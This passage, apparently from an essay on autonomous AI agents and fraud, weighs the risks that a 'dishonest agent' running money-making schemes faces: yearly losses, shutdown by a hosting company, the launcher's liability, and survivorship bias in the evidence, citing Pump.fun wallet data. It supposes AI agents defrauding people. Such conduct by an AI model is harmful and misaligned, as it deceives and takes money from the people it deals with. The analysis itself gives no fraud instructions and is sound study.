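If the chance of a total loss were 20 percent a year, a dishonest agent would have only a 33 percent chance of keeping its money for five years, even if every scheme made a profit. A hosting company could also shut the agent down after complaints. Prison can't deter software directly, but the person who launched the agent may be liable for what it does.

Most of the evidence concerns schemes large enough for researchers to notice or that ended in prosecution. Failed attempts often leave little trace, which makes fraud look more profitable than it is. The evidence also leaves out successful schemes that nobody recognized. Long and Huang found that 87.6 percent of about 4.32 million Pump.fun creator wallets launched only one token. Some creators may have used a new wallet for each launch, but many probably tried once, made little or nothing and gave up.
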